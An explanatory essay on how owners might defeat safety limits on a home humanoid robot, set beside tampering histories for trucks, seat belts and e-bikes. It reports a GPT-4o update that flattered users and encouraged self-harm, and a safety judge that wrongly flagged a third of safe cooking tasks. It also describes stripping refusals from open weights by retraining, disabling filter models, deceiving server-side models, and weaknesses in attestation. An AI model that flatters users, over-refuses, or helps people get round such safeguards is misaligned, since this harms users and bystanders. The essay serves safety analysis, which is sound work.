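The speed in the formula is the speed at which the hand and the person approach each other. If the robot walks forward at 1 metre per second while swinging its arm forward at 0.8, the hand hits the person at 1.8 metres per second with a force of 600 newtons. The robot may hit someone too hard just by walking into them. Counting half the robot's 60 kg, the formula gives about 650 newtons for an unpadded torso at the existing speed cap. This estimate is rough because the specification was written for industrial arms,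 but it suggests that the robot needs slower legs or a lot of padding, as well as slow arms.

Zanella and colleagues trace the limits partly to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find where pain began. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave a healthy adult some margin. They are untested for toddlers and frail older people, who may have much less. The rule for estimating the robot's effective mass is also imprecise. Experiments found that its estimates are often too high, which slows robots down unnecessarily, but can be too low in some postures.

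### An emergency stop by wire

The simplest emergency stop is a button wired to a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts power to the motors. The circuit runs no program, so the owner's software can't override it. The button must also cut the power that holds the brakes open.

Emergency-stop switches are very reliable. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a design from their employer, Siemens, in which two contactors back each other up. The pair has an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 79,000 years of operation. That estimate covers worn-out or faulty parts, not an owner who deliberately bypasses the switch. The design places a programmable safety controller between the button and the contactors, so only part of it would work regardless of what software was installed.

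Cutting the power is safe only if the robot can stand without it. A robot on a broad, wheeled base stops and stays in place, but one that balances on two legs falls over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because most machinery safety rules assume that an unpowered machine is harmless. If the home robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 410 joules. An arm holding nothing and moving at 0.8 metres per second has only 1.6 joules of kinetic energy, so even careful limits on the arms do almost nothing to reduce the danger of a fall.

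*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) classifies 126 recorded events in which people worked with humanoid robots. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 cases, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts of recorded events don't show how often a robot falls per hour of use.

Makers of legged robots therefore tend to bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting power to its motors. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit has a category 1 stop. According to MIT Technology Review, a robot might use the time before shutdown to put down what it is carrying and get onto all fours.

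Ding and colleagues tested a controlled stop meant to keep Unitree's G1 standing with its motors on. They interrupted the connection to the safety system in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. Stopping can take longer in the middle of a step because the robot has to put its foot down first. Stopping too abruptly can cause a fall.

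A controlled stop depends on the balancing software, so an owner who replaces that software may also break the emergency stop by accident. A wired timer would limit how long the robot could keep moving. Pressing the button would signal the software to stop the robot and also start the timer, which would cut the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the software had responded. A robot running the maker's software would be kneeling by then, while one whose software didn't respond to the button would keep moving until the power was cut and then fall.

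Padding can soften the fall and needs no software either. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that, in tests on a life-size humanoid, a protective layer cut the area of the robot's surface under very high pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. The tests included falls caused by a loss of power, but they measured how well the robot survived, and a person underneath would still have a 60 kg robot on top of them. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned way of falling, in which the robot puts out an arm to protect its head and hands. It did well in more than 5,000 falling scenarios, but it also protects the robot rather than bystanders, and an owner can remove it by installing different software.

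### A safety controller with its own firmware

Many robots have a safety controller between the wired button and the main computer. This small, separate computer monitors a few limits and stops the robot if it exceeds one. Agility Robotics first put Digit's safety controller outside the robot. The company explains in *Built for the Real World* that communication problems could then make Digit fall, so it moved the controller on board. The controller can now step in when the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision.

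For the home robot, such a controller could enforce the force and speed limits while the owner rewrote everything else. It would need its own sensors, because altered software on the main computer could otherwise send it false readings. It would need its own switch for the motor power, and the main computer should be unable to rewrite the controller's firmware. The maker could then leave the main computer open and lock only the controller, which would give free-software advocates most of what they ask for.

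But the controller is still a computer. Unlike a gear or a wired button, it can enforce a limit against the owner only while its firmware and settings stay locked. It is easier to lock than the main computer because its program is small and rarely needs to change. The maker could even store the program in read-only memory.

A safety program can also be isolated in name only. On the G1, Ding and colleagues ran theirs on the robot's ordinary computer, next to the balancing software. The program was meant to give industrial equipment a standard way to send the robot a stop command, and they state that it is not a certified safeguard. An owner with full control of that computer could change both programs.

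According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 may mark a shift from physical stops to limits monitored by software. The edition also sets rules for changing safety settings, including the use of checksums, which serve much the same purpose as digests. An inspector who has a record of the correct checksum can use it to detect a changed setting, but unlike a signature, a checksum doesn't stop an owner from changing the force cap.

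### Standards for home robots and humanoids

*Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers the home robot. ISO 10218 does not, because it excludes consumer products for domestic use. ISO 13482 assumes that people install and maintain the robot properly and use it as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. It is debatable whether this includes an owner who removes the force cap.

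A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover personal and commercial robots and takes physical contact with people into account. In September 2026 it was still awaiting final approval, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the proposed revision contains no limits or test methods. If the published version doesn't add them, a maker deciding how slow the gears should be will have to borrow the figures for industrial robots.

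Humanoids have no standard of their own yet. A guide covered by Le Fil Robotique examined five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. The most relevant is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, whose draft states that such robots may become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces closed to the public, so it would not apply in a home. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal rather than the way to reach it. Such a standard could allow a safe stop that depends entirely on software.

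Standards could instead favour limits that still hold after an owner modifies the robot. ISO 10218-1 now requires makers of industrial robots to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a standard for home robots counted removing a software cap as foreseeable misuse, makers would have a reason to build the cap into the gears.

ISO 10218-1 already gives weak robots a similar advantage. If an arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at most 0.25 metres per second, its safety controls can meet a lower standard of reliability. By the contact formula, such an arm with an empty hand strikes a chest with about 83 newtons, so safety depends less on the controls.

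### Blades, new parts and heavy pots

An owner can defeat a force limit by giving the robot something sharp. A force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a suitcase, produces a hundred times as much pressure through a blade tip of 1 square millimetre as through a pad of 1 square centimetre. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurers' association, shows that for small areas of contact the safe force shrinks in proportion to the area. The problem also arises in ordinary use, since a home robot may have to chop onions. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots raised it in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife is acceptable.

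An owner with a workbench can also fit a stronger motor or different gears, and signature checks can't detect the change if the new parts contain no electronics. But each owner has to buy the parts and do the work, whereas a software change can be downloaded. Rebuilding an arm could easily cost the $500 that put off nearly all the owners in the earlier example. A mechanic can also spot a new gearbox more easily than a changed setting. Some changes will be accidental, such as when a repairer fits a replacement motor that happens to be stronger.

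The greater obstacle is that people buy robots to do work. A hand limited to 0.25 metres per second takes four seconds to cross a metre of worktop. An arm built too weak to lift a heavy pot disappoints its owner every day, whereas a software cap could allow more force when nobody is nearby. Keeping the robot away from people altogether doesn't solve the problem either because, as an expert told Tech Briefs in *Safety in Motion*, a humanoid's main value is in touching things.

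Some parts of the robot, such as its legs, have to be strong. To stand up, a 60 kg robot has to push its legs against the floor with nearly 600 newtons, six times the force cap on its arms, and it has to push harder to climb stairs. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* counts ten cases in which a swinging leg hit someone. A maker can replace the legs with wheels, which would also remove most of the risk of falling, but the robot could then no longer carry the laundry upstairs.

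## Safeguards in trained models and on the maker's servers

A gearbox works the same way whether the robot is pressing on a pillow or a person, so only the robot's AI model can refuse a request to hold a guest down. Whether that refusal binds the owner depends mainly on where the model runs. If it runs on the robot, the owner has its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and can change them. If it runs on the maker's server, the owner can only send it requests.

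*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two of OpenAI's language models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and OpenAI can't recall the copies. People download the model more than 3 million times a month.

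### Teaching a robot to refuse

Many new robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a model learns mostly from demonstrations of chores, which don't teach it what to refuse. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in risk, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove.

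Researchers first trained a real robot arm only on safe tasks. It then completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones. When they added an equal number of training examples in which the arm approached a hazardous task and then withdrew, hazardous completions fell to 0.4 per cent, while safe completions stayed at 47.4 per cent. Each figure is an average across five kinds of task, with 100 attempts at each instruction. The tests used a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

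A robot arm can look safe only because it is too clumsy to complete a hazardous task, for example if it drops a knife. In simulation, the researchers therefore also counted how often the arm reached the point where harm was almost unavoidable. For one model, π0, refusal training cut this from 61 to 6 per cent of hazardous attempts. Most of the remaining failures came from pairs of safe and hazardous tasks that looked nearly alike.

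Trained refusals can therefore work well as long as the owner does not alter them. But in the first half of the experiment, training on safe chores also made the models better at the hazardous versions, so an owner who means no harm may teach the home robot a new skill's dangerous uses along with the skill itself.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini Robotics models, combines several methods. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes further training on questions about physical safety, some of which come from real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds reasoning about safety before the robot acts, along with separate systems for avoiding collisions. The company's researchers have also tried giving models a "constitution", a written set of rules for robot behaviour. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports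 that, with the best constitution, a model's judgements matched people's in 84.3 per cent of cases. A constitution stored on the robot would be the easiest of these safeguards for an owner to change, because it is ordinary text.

### A robot model that works offline

In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced a model that runs entirely on the robot and needs no network. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, says that developers can adapt it to a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. The second version learns faster. On one type of arm new to both versions, it reached a 53.3 per cent success rate after the longest training, compared with 6.7 per cent for the first (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

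Easy retraining is a selling point, but it makes a model's refusals hard to enforce. Google DeepMind lists deliberate circumvention of safety features among the risks of misuse in its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*. As of July 2026, the company supplied the second version of the model only to selected testers, so it could at least choose who received the weights. Developers of other robot models, including OpenVLA and π0, have released their weights publicly.

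Google DeepMind relies on more than the on-device model for safety. In 2025, Parada wrote that the company used its Live API, an online service, to check whether requests were safe. A robot working offline would presumably lack that check. The 2026 document recommends pairing the model with force-limiting controllers, hardware safety mechanisms, and a second model that reasons about safety.

These layers guard against the model's mistakes, but an owner can switch off a second model that runs on the same computer. Casper and colleagues call such outside filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. Owners may have everyday reasons to disable them. When Chen and colleagues used a separate model to judge their robot arm's actions, it caught 77 per cent of hazardous tasks on average. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category, which would annoy anyone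 who wanted help with cooking.

### Weights that resist retraining

An owner who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 21 open-weight language models reliably kept its refusals after being altered. A signed policy can stop a robot from loading altered weights, but only if the owner can't bypass the robot's boot lock. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the weights harder to retrain.

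In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the text used to train language models with 6.9 billion weights, so that the models would not learn it. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

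The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed. The models still lacked most of it after 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their longest attempts took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost their creators more than $200,000. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in their input. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper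 Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear under different retraining conditions.

Later work has improved on simple filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and phrases, instead of whole documents, made models up to ten times as resistant as models treated with a leading method of erasing knowledge after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. Their model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, 20 times as many as a model protected by filtering alone. That is still only about one ten-thousandth as much text as it was originally trained on.

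In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the model protected by filtering alone caught up after about 100,000 tokens of retraining, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million. The token counts aren't comparable, because the two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of catching up. But a maker who advertises "retraining-resistant" weights should have to say what the attacker was trying to restore.

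Filtering faces a more basic difficulty in a home robot, because holding a person down takes no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. A robot that can steady a grandparent on the stairs already has most of the skill needed to hold someone down, and removing that skill would make it useless as a helper. Filtering might keep a robot from knowing which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, but then it couldn't warn anyone about them.

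Resistance to retraining also makes only the first modification more expensive. Once someone has retrained the model, other owners can copy the resulting file for almost nothing. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. The home robot's boot lock might still reject a retrained model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers, before they release a model, to assess the altered versions people could make from it. A robot maker could do the same by testing how much harm its robot can do once the refusals are removed. The result would depend on the robot's motors, its speed and any other remaining limits.

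### What a server can refuse

If a maker runs the model on its own server, the owner can't retrain it to remove its refusals, but might still mislead it, for instance by describing a guest as a training dummy. The maker can also correct the model for every robot at once.

Keeping a 60 kg robot upright takes many corrections a second, and a network may be slow or fail, so the robot's own computer has to handle balance. The maker would probably put only the planning on the server. When the owner says "clear the table", the server works out the steps and the robot's computer carries them out. That computer can still move the arms without the server, so the owner could control them remotely or install another model. Planning on the server also means sending pictures of the home to the maker.

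What the server can do is refuse to help a robot whose software has changed. The maker could withhold several things, with different effects on other people:

- **Planning.** The owner loses a useful service, and the robot probably does less, so bystanders are no worse off.
- **Updates.** The owner misses new features, but a robot without security fixes is easier for strangers to take over, so the maker should keep supplying those.
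- **Maps.** A robot that relies on the server's map to avoid the nursery and the stairs may become more dangerous without it.

A maker who wants to protect bystanders should therefore withhold planning first. The maker also needs a reliable way to detect changes to the robot, since altered software could report that it was the original.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is meant to solve this problem. In remote attestation, a machine sends a server a signed report of what software it is running. This uses the same hash functions and signatures as secure boot, plus a protected chip that keeps a private key and a short running record. It could work as follows on the home robot.

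1. In the factory, the chip receives or generates a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the robot starts, the chip's record is zero. The fixed start-up code computes the digest of the next program and sends it to the chip before running that program, which does the same for the one after it, and so on through the settings file.
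3. The chip never overwrites its record with a new digest. It combines the two. If *R* is the current record, *d* the new digest and *H* the hash function, the new record is *H*(*R*, *d*). Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value or undo an earlier entry.
4. The robot asks the server for help, and the server replies with a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the record together with that number and returns both. Because the number is new, the owner can't send a report saved from before the change.
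6. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the number, then compares the record with those of approved software. If everything matches, it gives the robot a pass that is valid for, say, one day.

Suppose the owner gets past secure boot and raises the force cap from 100 newtons to 900. The digest of the settings file now begins b05a instead of 7c1e, so the final record changes too. The robot starts and its arms work, but the server provides no plans because the record doesn't match one it accepts.

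The maker can accept some changes and reject others. If the signed report includes the cap's value along with the digests, the server can accept any value up to 100 newtons. The owner could then lower the cap to 60 newtons for a toddler's visit without losing the service, provided the robot allows that change.

Neither a signature check nor an attestation report detects a stronger motor or a gun bolted to the robot's back. If the owner compromises the fixed start-up code, altered software may be able to record the original software's digests in place of its own.

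The private key is another weak point, because the owner can physically attack the chip that holds it. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to servers could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. Both companies replied that they do not claim their products can withstand such attacks. Those products are mostly used in guarded data centres, but a robot is in its owner's hands, so its maker needs a chip designed to resist physical attacks by the owner. The maker should also give each robot its own key, so that it can block a stolen key without cutting off every customer.

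### DJI stops blocking flights

In 2013, the Chinese drone maker DJI began limiting where its customers could fly. It largely stopped more than a decade later. According to Fortune (2015), a drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot, and would not enter restricted airspace. This resembles the home robot's forbidden areas, except that the people at risk were in aircraft or on the ground below.

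On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing its own map in the US with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. Pilots still need the FAA's permission to fly there. DJI had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024.

DJI gave its reasons in a second post that week:

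- Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. In more than ten years they had not made location blocking compulsory, and had chosen other measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate.
- Pilots could get instant approval from an automated FAA system but then had to apply to DJI as well and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. This delayed businesses and, more seriously, emergency services.
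- DJI had drawn its zones around airports from international guidelines that did not always match the FAA's, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

DJI denied that US politics had influenced the decision. It also said the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

Critics doubted that warnings were enough. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots can bypass them, and that an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft around the time DJI removed the zones. One collision can't show whether warnings work less well than blocking. An article in Commercial UAV News makes the stronger objection that Remote ID has technical limits and many older drones probably don't comply, so airports and emergency services shouldn't rely on it alone to detect drones.

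The delays are a serious drawback of letting a maker decide. A household that had turned its nursery into an office might similarly have to send the robot's maker an application and wait for a reply. A limit under the maker's control also lasts only as long as the maker wants it. People living near an airport had no say when DJI changed its policy. Pilots received the change by connecting the app to the internet and tapping "Update", so those who stayed offline could keep the stricter limits.

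### One flaw and 7,000 vacuums

A year later, DJI's robot vacuum cleaner, the Romo, showed the risk of making thousands of machines depend on one server. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his Romo with a video game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the credentials for his vacuum also gave access to the camera feeds, microphones and floor maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. According to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), the flaw also allowed strangers to control the vacuums.

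DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw in late January 2026, before two outside researchers reported it, and that it saw no evidence of misuse. Tom's Hardware reports that Azdoufal alerted The Verge, which contacted DJI, and that DJI fixed the problem by mid-February. Azdoufal received $30,000 for exposing the flaw. TechSpot reports that he has since found more weaknesses, including one so severe that The Verge withheld the details.

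DJI says its Romo robot vacuum is certified to the European consumer-device standard EN 303 645. The certification didn't prevent a server mistake from exposing customers' homes. Locking the vacuums' software more tightly wouldn't have helped either, because the server was giving the wrong person access.

Central control made the repair easier. DJI's fix required nothing from customers, whereas Roborock never fixed some flaws in vacuums it had already sold. But a similar flaw in the home robot's server could let a stranger control the arms of 100,000 robots. The maker can greatly reduce the damage from a break-in by letting the server send plans or withhold help but not change the force cap, and by having the robot's own safety controller check every movement.

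### Owners who disconnect

The maker also has to decide what the robot does when it can't reach the server. If it carries on as usual, an owner can avoid every check by disconnecting it. If it stops when its one-day pass expires, a two-day server failure stops all 100,000 robots, including unaltered ones. A 30-day pass would outlast most failures, but a robot altered just after a check could keep its pass for a month.

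If the maker shuts down, even the longest pass will eventually expire. A robot that needs the server to move then becomes useless, and one that needs it only for planning becomes much less useful. The maker could promise a final update that removes the check, but a company that has run out of money may not be able to deliver it. Customers who worry about this have good reason to want a robot that works offline, even if they never intend to change the force cap.

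Some owners already disconnect their robots, including the vacuum owners who use Valetudo and the engineer with the iLife A11. These owners may only want privacy, but the maker still loses its influence over them.

That influence depends on how much better the robot works with the server than without it. In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests of learning new tasks, its larger flagship model succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts, its on-device model in about 68 per cent, and the best earlier on-device model in about 53 per cent. An owner may leave the force cap alone if disconnecting would halve the robot's usefulness, but may raise it if the loss would be only a tenth. As models that fit on a robot improve, the maker has less to withhold. It can deny an altered robot new plans and new skills, but a robot with a good enough local model can keep working with a cap of 900 newtons.

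## How often owners remove safeguards and what harm follows

The case for locking the home robot's force cap depends partly on how many owners would raise the cap and how many people they would hurt. Nobody has published either figure for home robots. The available counts come from other machines, mainly diesel trucks, cars and electric bicycles, whose owners have had years to remove safeguards.

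### Half a million diesel pickups

Diesel pickups are the best-measured case. A "full delete" removes or disables all of a truck's emissions controls, including filters, catalysts and the software that runs them. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates that 557,478 pickups had a full delete between 2009 and 2019. That is about 15 per cent of the 3.8 million pickups in the same size class that were on the road in 2016 and new enough to have these controls. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says the report appears to be the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of emissions tampering.

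The agency used tool sales to estimate the number of altered trucks. A full delete almost always requires altered engine software, and investigators had obtained sales records for 45 lines of products that supply it. They assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, because sellers generally restrict each copy to one vehicle at a time.

Sales records confirmed 352,109 of the 557,478 trucks, and the agency estimated the rest, more than a third of the total. For some products it had only a distributor's records, so it assumed that the distributor had handled 25, 50 or 75 per cent of all sales. If a distributor had sold 3,000 copies, the agency would count 4,000 trucks at 75 per cent, but 12,000 at 25 per cent. The confirmed trucks alone make up 9 per cent of the fleet.

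The true number could be higher, because the EPA had no sales data for another 12 product lines and left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. It could also be lower if some buyers never used the software or moved it from one truck to another. The agency says the report does not estimate how common tampering is nationwide.

The agency estimated the added pollution by multiplying the number of altered trucks by their remaining miles and by the increase in emissions per mile. In tests, trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. A modern pickup emits about 0.2 grams per mile, while an altered one emitted 8 to 10 grams in one standard test. At 9 grams per mile, an altered truck that travels another 100,000 miles releases an extra 880 kg, or nearly one US ton. The agency estimated that all the altered trucks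 together would release an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their remaining lives, or about one ton each, plus 5,000 tons of soot and other particles.

Removing a more effective safeguard does more damage. Pickups with the newest type of emissions controls made up 37 per cent of those altered but produced 58 per cent of the extra nitrogen oxides. The same would be true of the home robot if its maker relied on an effective software cap to limit very strong arms.

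Owners removed the controls to save money and time on maintenance, use less fuel, gain power or customise their trucks. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old when they were altered, so worn-out parts probably don't explain most of the removals.

### Checking trucks on the road

Newer studies examine the trucks themselves. *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact* (Fulper, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) describes checks by the EPA and its contractor on medium and heavy vehicles in Colorado and New Jersey. At one Colorado auction in July 2024, they tested all 67 vehicles on site and found 3 that had possibly been tampered with. In one New Jersey group in spring 2024, 10 of 51 vehicles were suspect. The share of suspect vehicles ranged from 2 to 20 per cent across all the groups, but no group had more than 91 vehicles. Colorado also bans the sale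 of tampered vehicles, so an auction there may attract fewer of them.

European researchers have checked far more trucks by following them with a car that samples their exhaust. *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing* (Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,969 heavy vehicles in six countries between 2016 and 2023. In 2023, 8 per cent of the vehicles checked in Germany had suspicious or high nitrogen oxide emissions, compared with 34 per cent in Slovakia and 41 per cent in Czechia.

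A broken part can pollute as much as a disabled one, so these figures are not tampering rates. Authorities stopped and inspected 141 of the suspect trucks. Among those with the highest emissions, inspectors found tampering in 38 per cent in Czechia in 2022 and 27 per cent in Denmark in 2020. Most of the others had defects or software problems. Tampering and defects also overlap, because some operators disable the controls when a part fails so they can keep driving without repairing it. Inspectors can miss well-hidden tampering, so the true shares may be higher.

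Enforcement appears to reduce tampering. Germany's share of suspicious and high emitters fell from about 28 per cent in 2019 to 8 per cent in 2023, although stricter standards for new trucks explain part of the drop. In Czechia in 2022, the share was 39 per cent by day, when police usually made their checks, and 70 per cent at night. In the US, 25.6 per cent of pickups in North Dakota had been altered, compared with as few as 2.7 per cent elsewhere, according to the EPA's 2020 data. Komanoff (2020), in *New York, U.S. Must Reverse the Charges on Diesel Tampering*, says California prevents tampering more diligently than New York, and estimates that New York could gain more than $120 million in health benefits by matching it.

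There is still no firm count of commercial trucks in the US with tampered emissions controls. Allen Schaeffer, who heads an engine industry group, says it is reasonable to assume that some tampering occurs, mainly for economic reasons (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026, *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*).

### Cars that wouldn't start without seat belts

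Diesel owners who remove emissions controls mostly harm other people. But owners also disable safeguards that protect the people inside their own vehicles, as many of the millions of Americans who bought cars with seat-belt interlocks in 1974 did.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, found that few people wore seat belts. Cars from 1972 onwards had a warning light and buzzer, but drivers easily got around them. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that cars built from August 15, 1973 therefore had to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had sat down and then pulled out or fastened their belts.

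Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, measured the result for the government. Observers in 19 cities recorded who was wearing a belt, and interviewers then telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. One in three said someone had permanently disabled the interlock. Another 13 per cent left it working but got around it on some or most trips. The share of people in the front seats of these cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64 per cent in February 1974 to 41 per cent by November.

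The interlock still seems to have worked better than the buzzer. In 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer, use of both belts stayed between 3 and 6 per cent. Belt use rose about eightfold when the interlock was introduced, even though a third of owners had disabled it. Some of the increase may have come from a new one-piece belt that arrived at the same time.

The interviews also show who disabled it:

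- **Heavy users.** Among people who drove less than 10,000 miles a year, 28 per cent had a disabled interlock. Among those who drove at least 20,000, the figure was 43 per cent.
- **Long-term owners.** The share was 30 per cent among people who had owned the car for up to six months and 40 per cent among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.
- **Uncomfortable drivers.** The most common reasons for getting around the interlock were inconvenience, discomfort and short trips. Only 5 per cent of all drivers said they had done so because they opposed it on principle.

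Faults gave even careful drivers a reason to dislike the system. Nearly one driver in five reported a malfunction, and 9 per cent had a car that wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. If the home robot's arm sometimes stopped for no reason while holding a pan, its owner might remove the force cap even if they didn't want the arm to press harder.

Another 23 per cent of drivers had a working interlock but wanted to disable it. Nearly nine in ten of these said they had never got around to it, while 5 per cent found it too complicated and 2 per cent mentioned the law. This supports the makers' argument that a modest obstacle stops many people, since disabling the interlock was a simple job. But the cars were at most about 18 months old, and some of these drivers might have disabled it later.

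### How Congress ended the interlock

Congress ended the interlock requirement after about fourteen months. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a memo to President Ford, described a bill that would prohibit both the interlock and continuous buzzers. The bill became law on October 27 as the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974), and the requirement ended two days later. Only 36 per cent of the drivers in the government's survey viewed the interlock favourably. The columnist Phyllis Schlafly called it ridiculous and admitted to bypassing the one in a newly bought car.

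No rule had required owners to keep the interlock working. NHTSA explained in a letter about the change that its regulations covered only what carmakers installed at the factory, not what anyone disconnected afterwards.

Automotive Fleet reports that, in a later survey, overall belt use had dropped to about 20 per cent, from 25 per cent three years earlier, with progressively lower rates in models from 1975 to 1977. Owners' complaints had led to the safeguard's removal from new cars for everyone, including the 39 per cent of drivers who had a working interlock and didn't want to disable it. A robot maker whose safeguards annoy customers risks a similar outcome, because customers can complain to legislators as well as disable the safeguards themselves.

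The same may be happening with diesel trucks. Many inject a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and their software cuts engine power if the fluid runs out. In February 2026, the EPA (2026) said that new diesel road trucks from model year 2027 must not lose power suddenly and severely when the fluid runs out. Environmental groups object to removing power cuts altogether. NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026) calls the cuts the main way to ensure that trucks comply, and predicts that removing them will encourage tampering.

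The 1974 experience suggests that gentler power cuts could also reduce tampering, because owners would have less reason to remove the whole system. NRDC's argument is strongest for drivers who would never alter their trucks but might let the fluid run out if the truck kept its full power. Power cuts have little effect on someone who has already installed software that disables the controls.

### Faster e-bikes

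The speed limit on electric bicycles is closer to the home robot's speed cap. On a pedelec, the most common type in Europe, the motor stops helping at 25 km/h. DEKRA's *Why tuning up a pedelec can have devastating consequences* says the limit seems to bother many owners, who buy tuning kits online.

Estimates of how many riders modify their pedelecs vary widely. Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026), in *Users of modified pedelecs*, conducted 1,006 interviews online and in the field in Czechia and found that 10 per cent of riders had a modified bike. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, cites an estimate of one in three for Germany in *How fast do pedelec and speed pedelec riders cycle*, but says that "hard figures are missing" on the practice. The Czech figure could be too low because people may not admit to an illegal modification, or too high because online surveys can attract enthusiasts.

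The Czech riders with modified bikes tended to be younger and male and to ride further each year. They were also less likely to wear helmets, drank more before riding and had worse crash records. People who ride further and take more risks would probably crash more on any bike, so this doesn't show that removing the limit caused the crashes. Speed could still add to the danger. A bike travelling at 35 km/h has almost twice the kinetic energy of one at 25 km/h, and DEKRA warns that brakes designed for the lower speed can overheat and fail.

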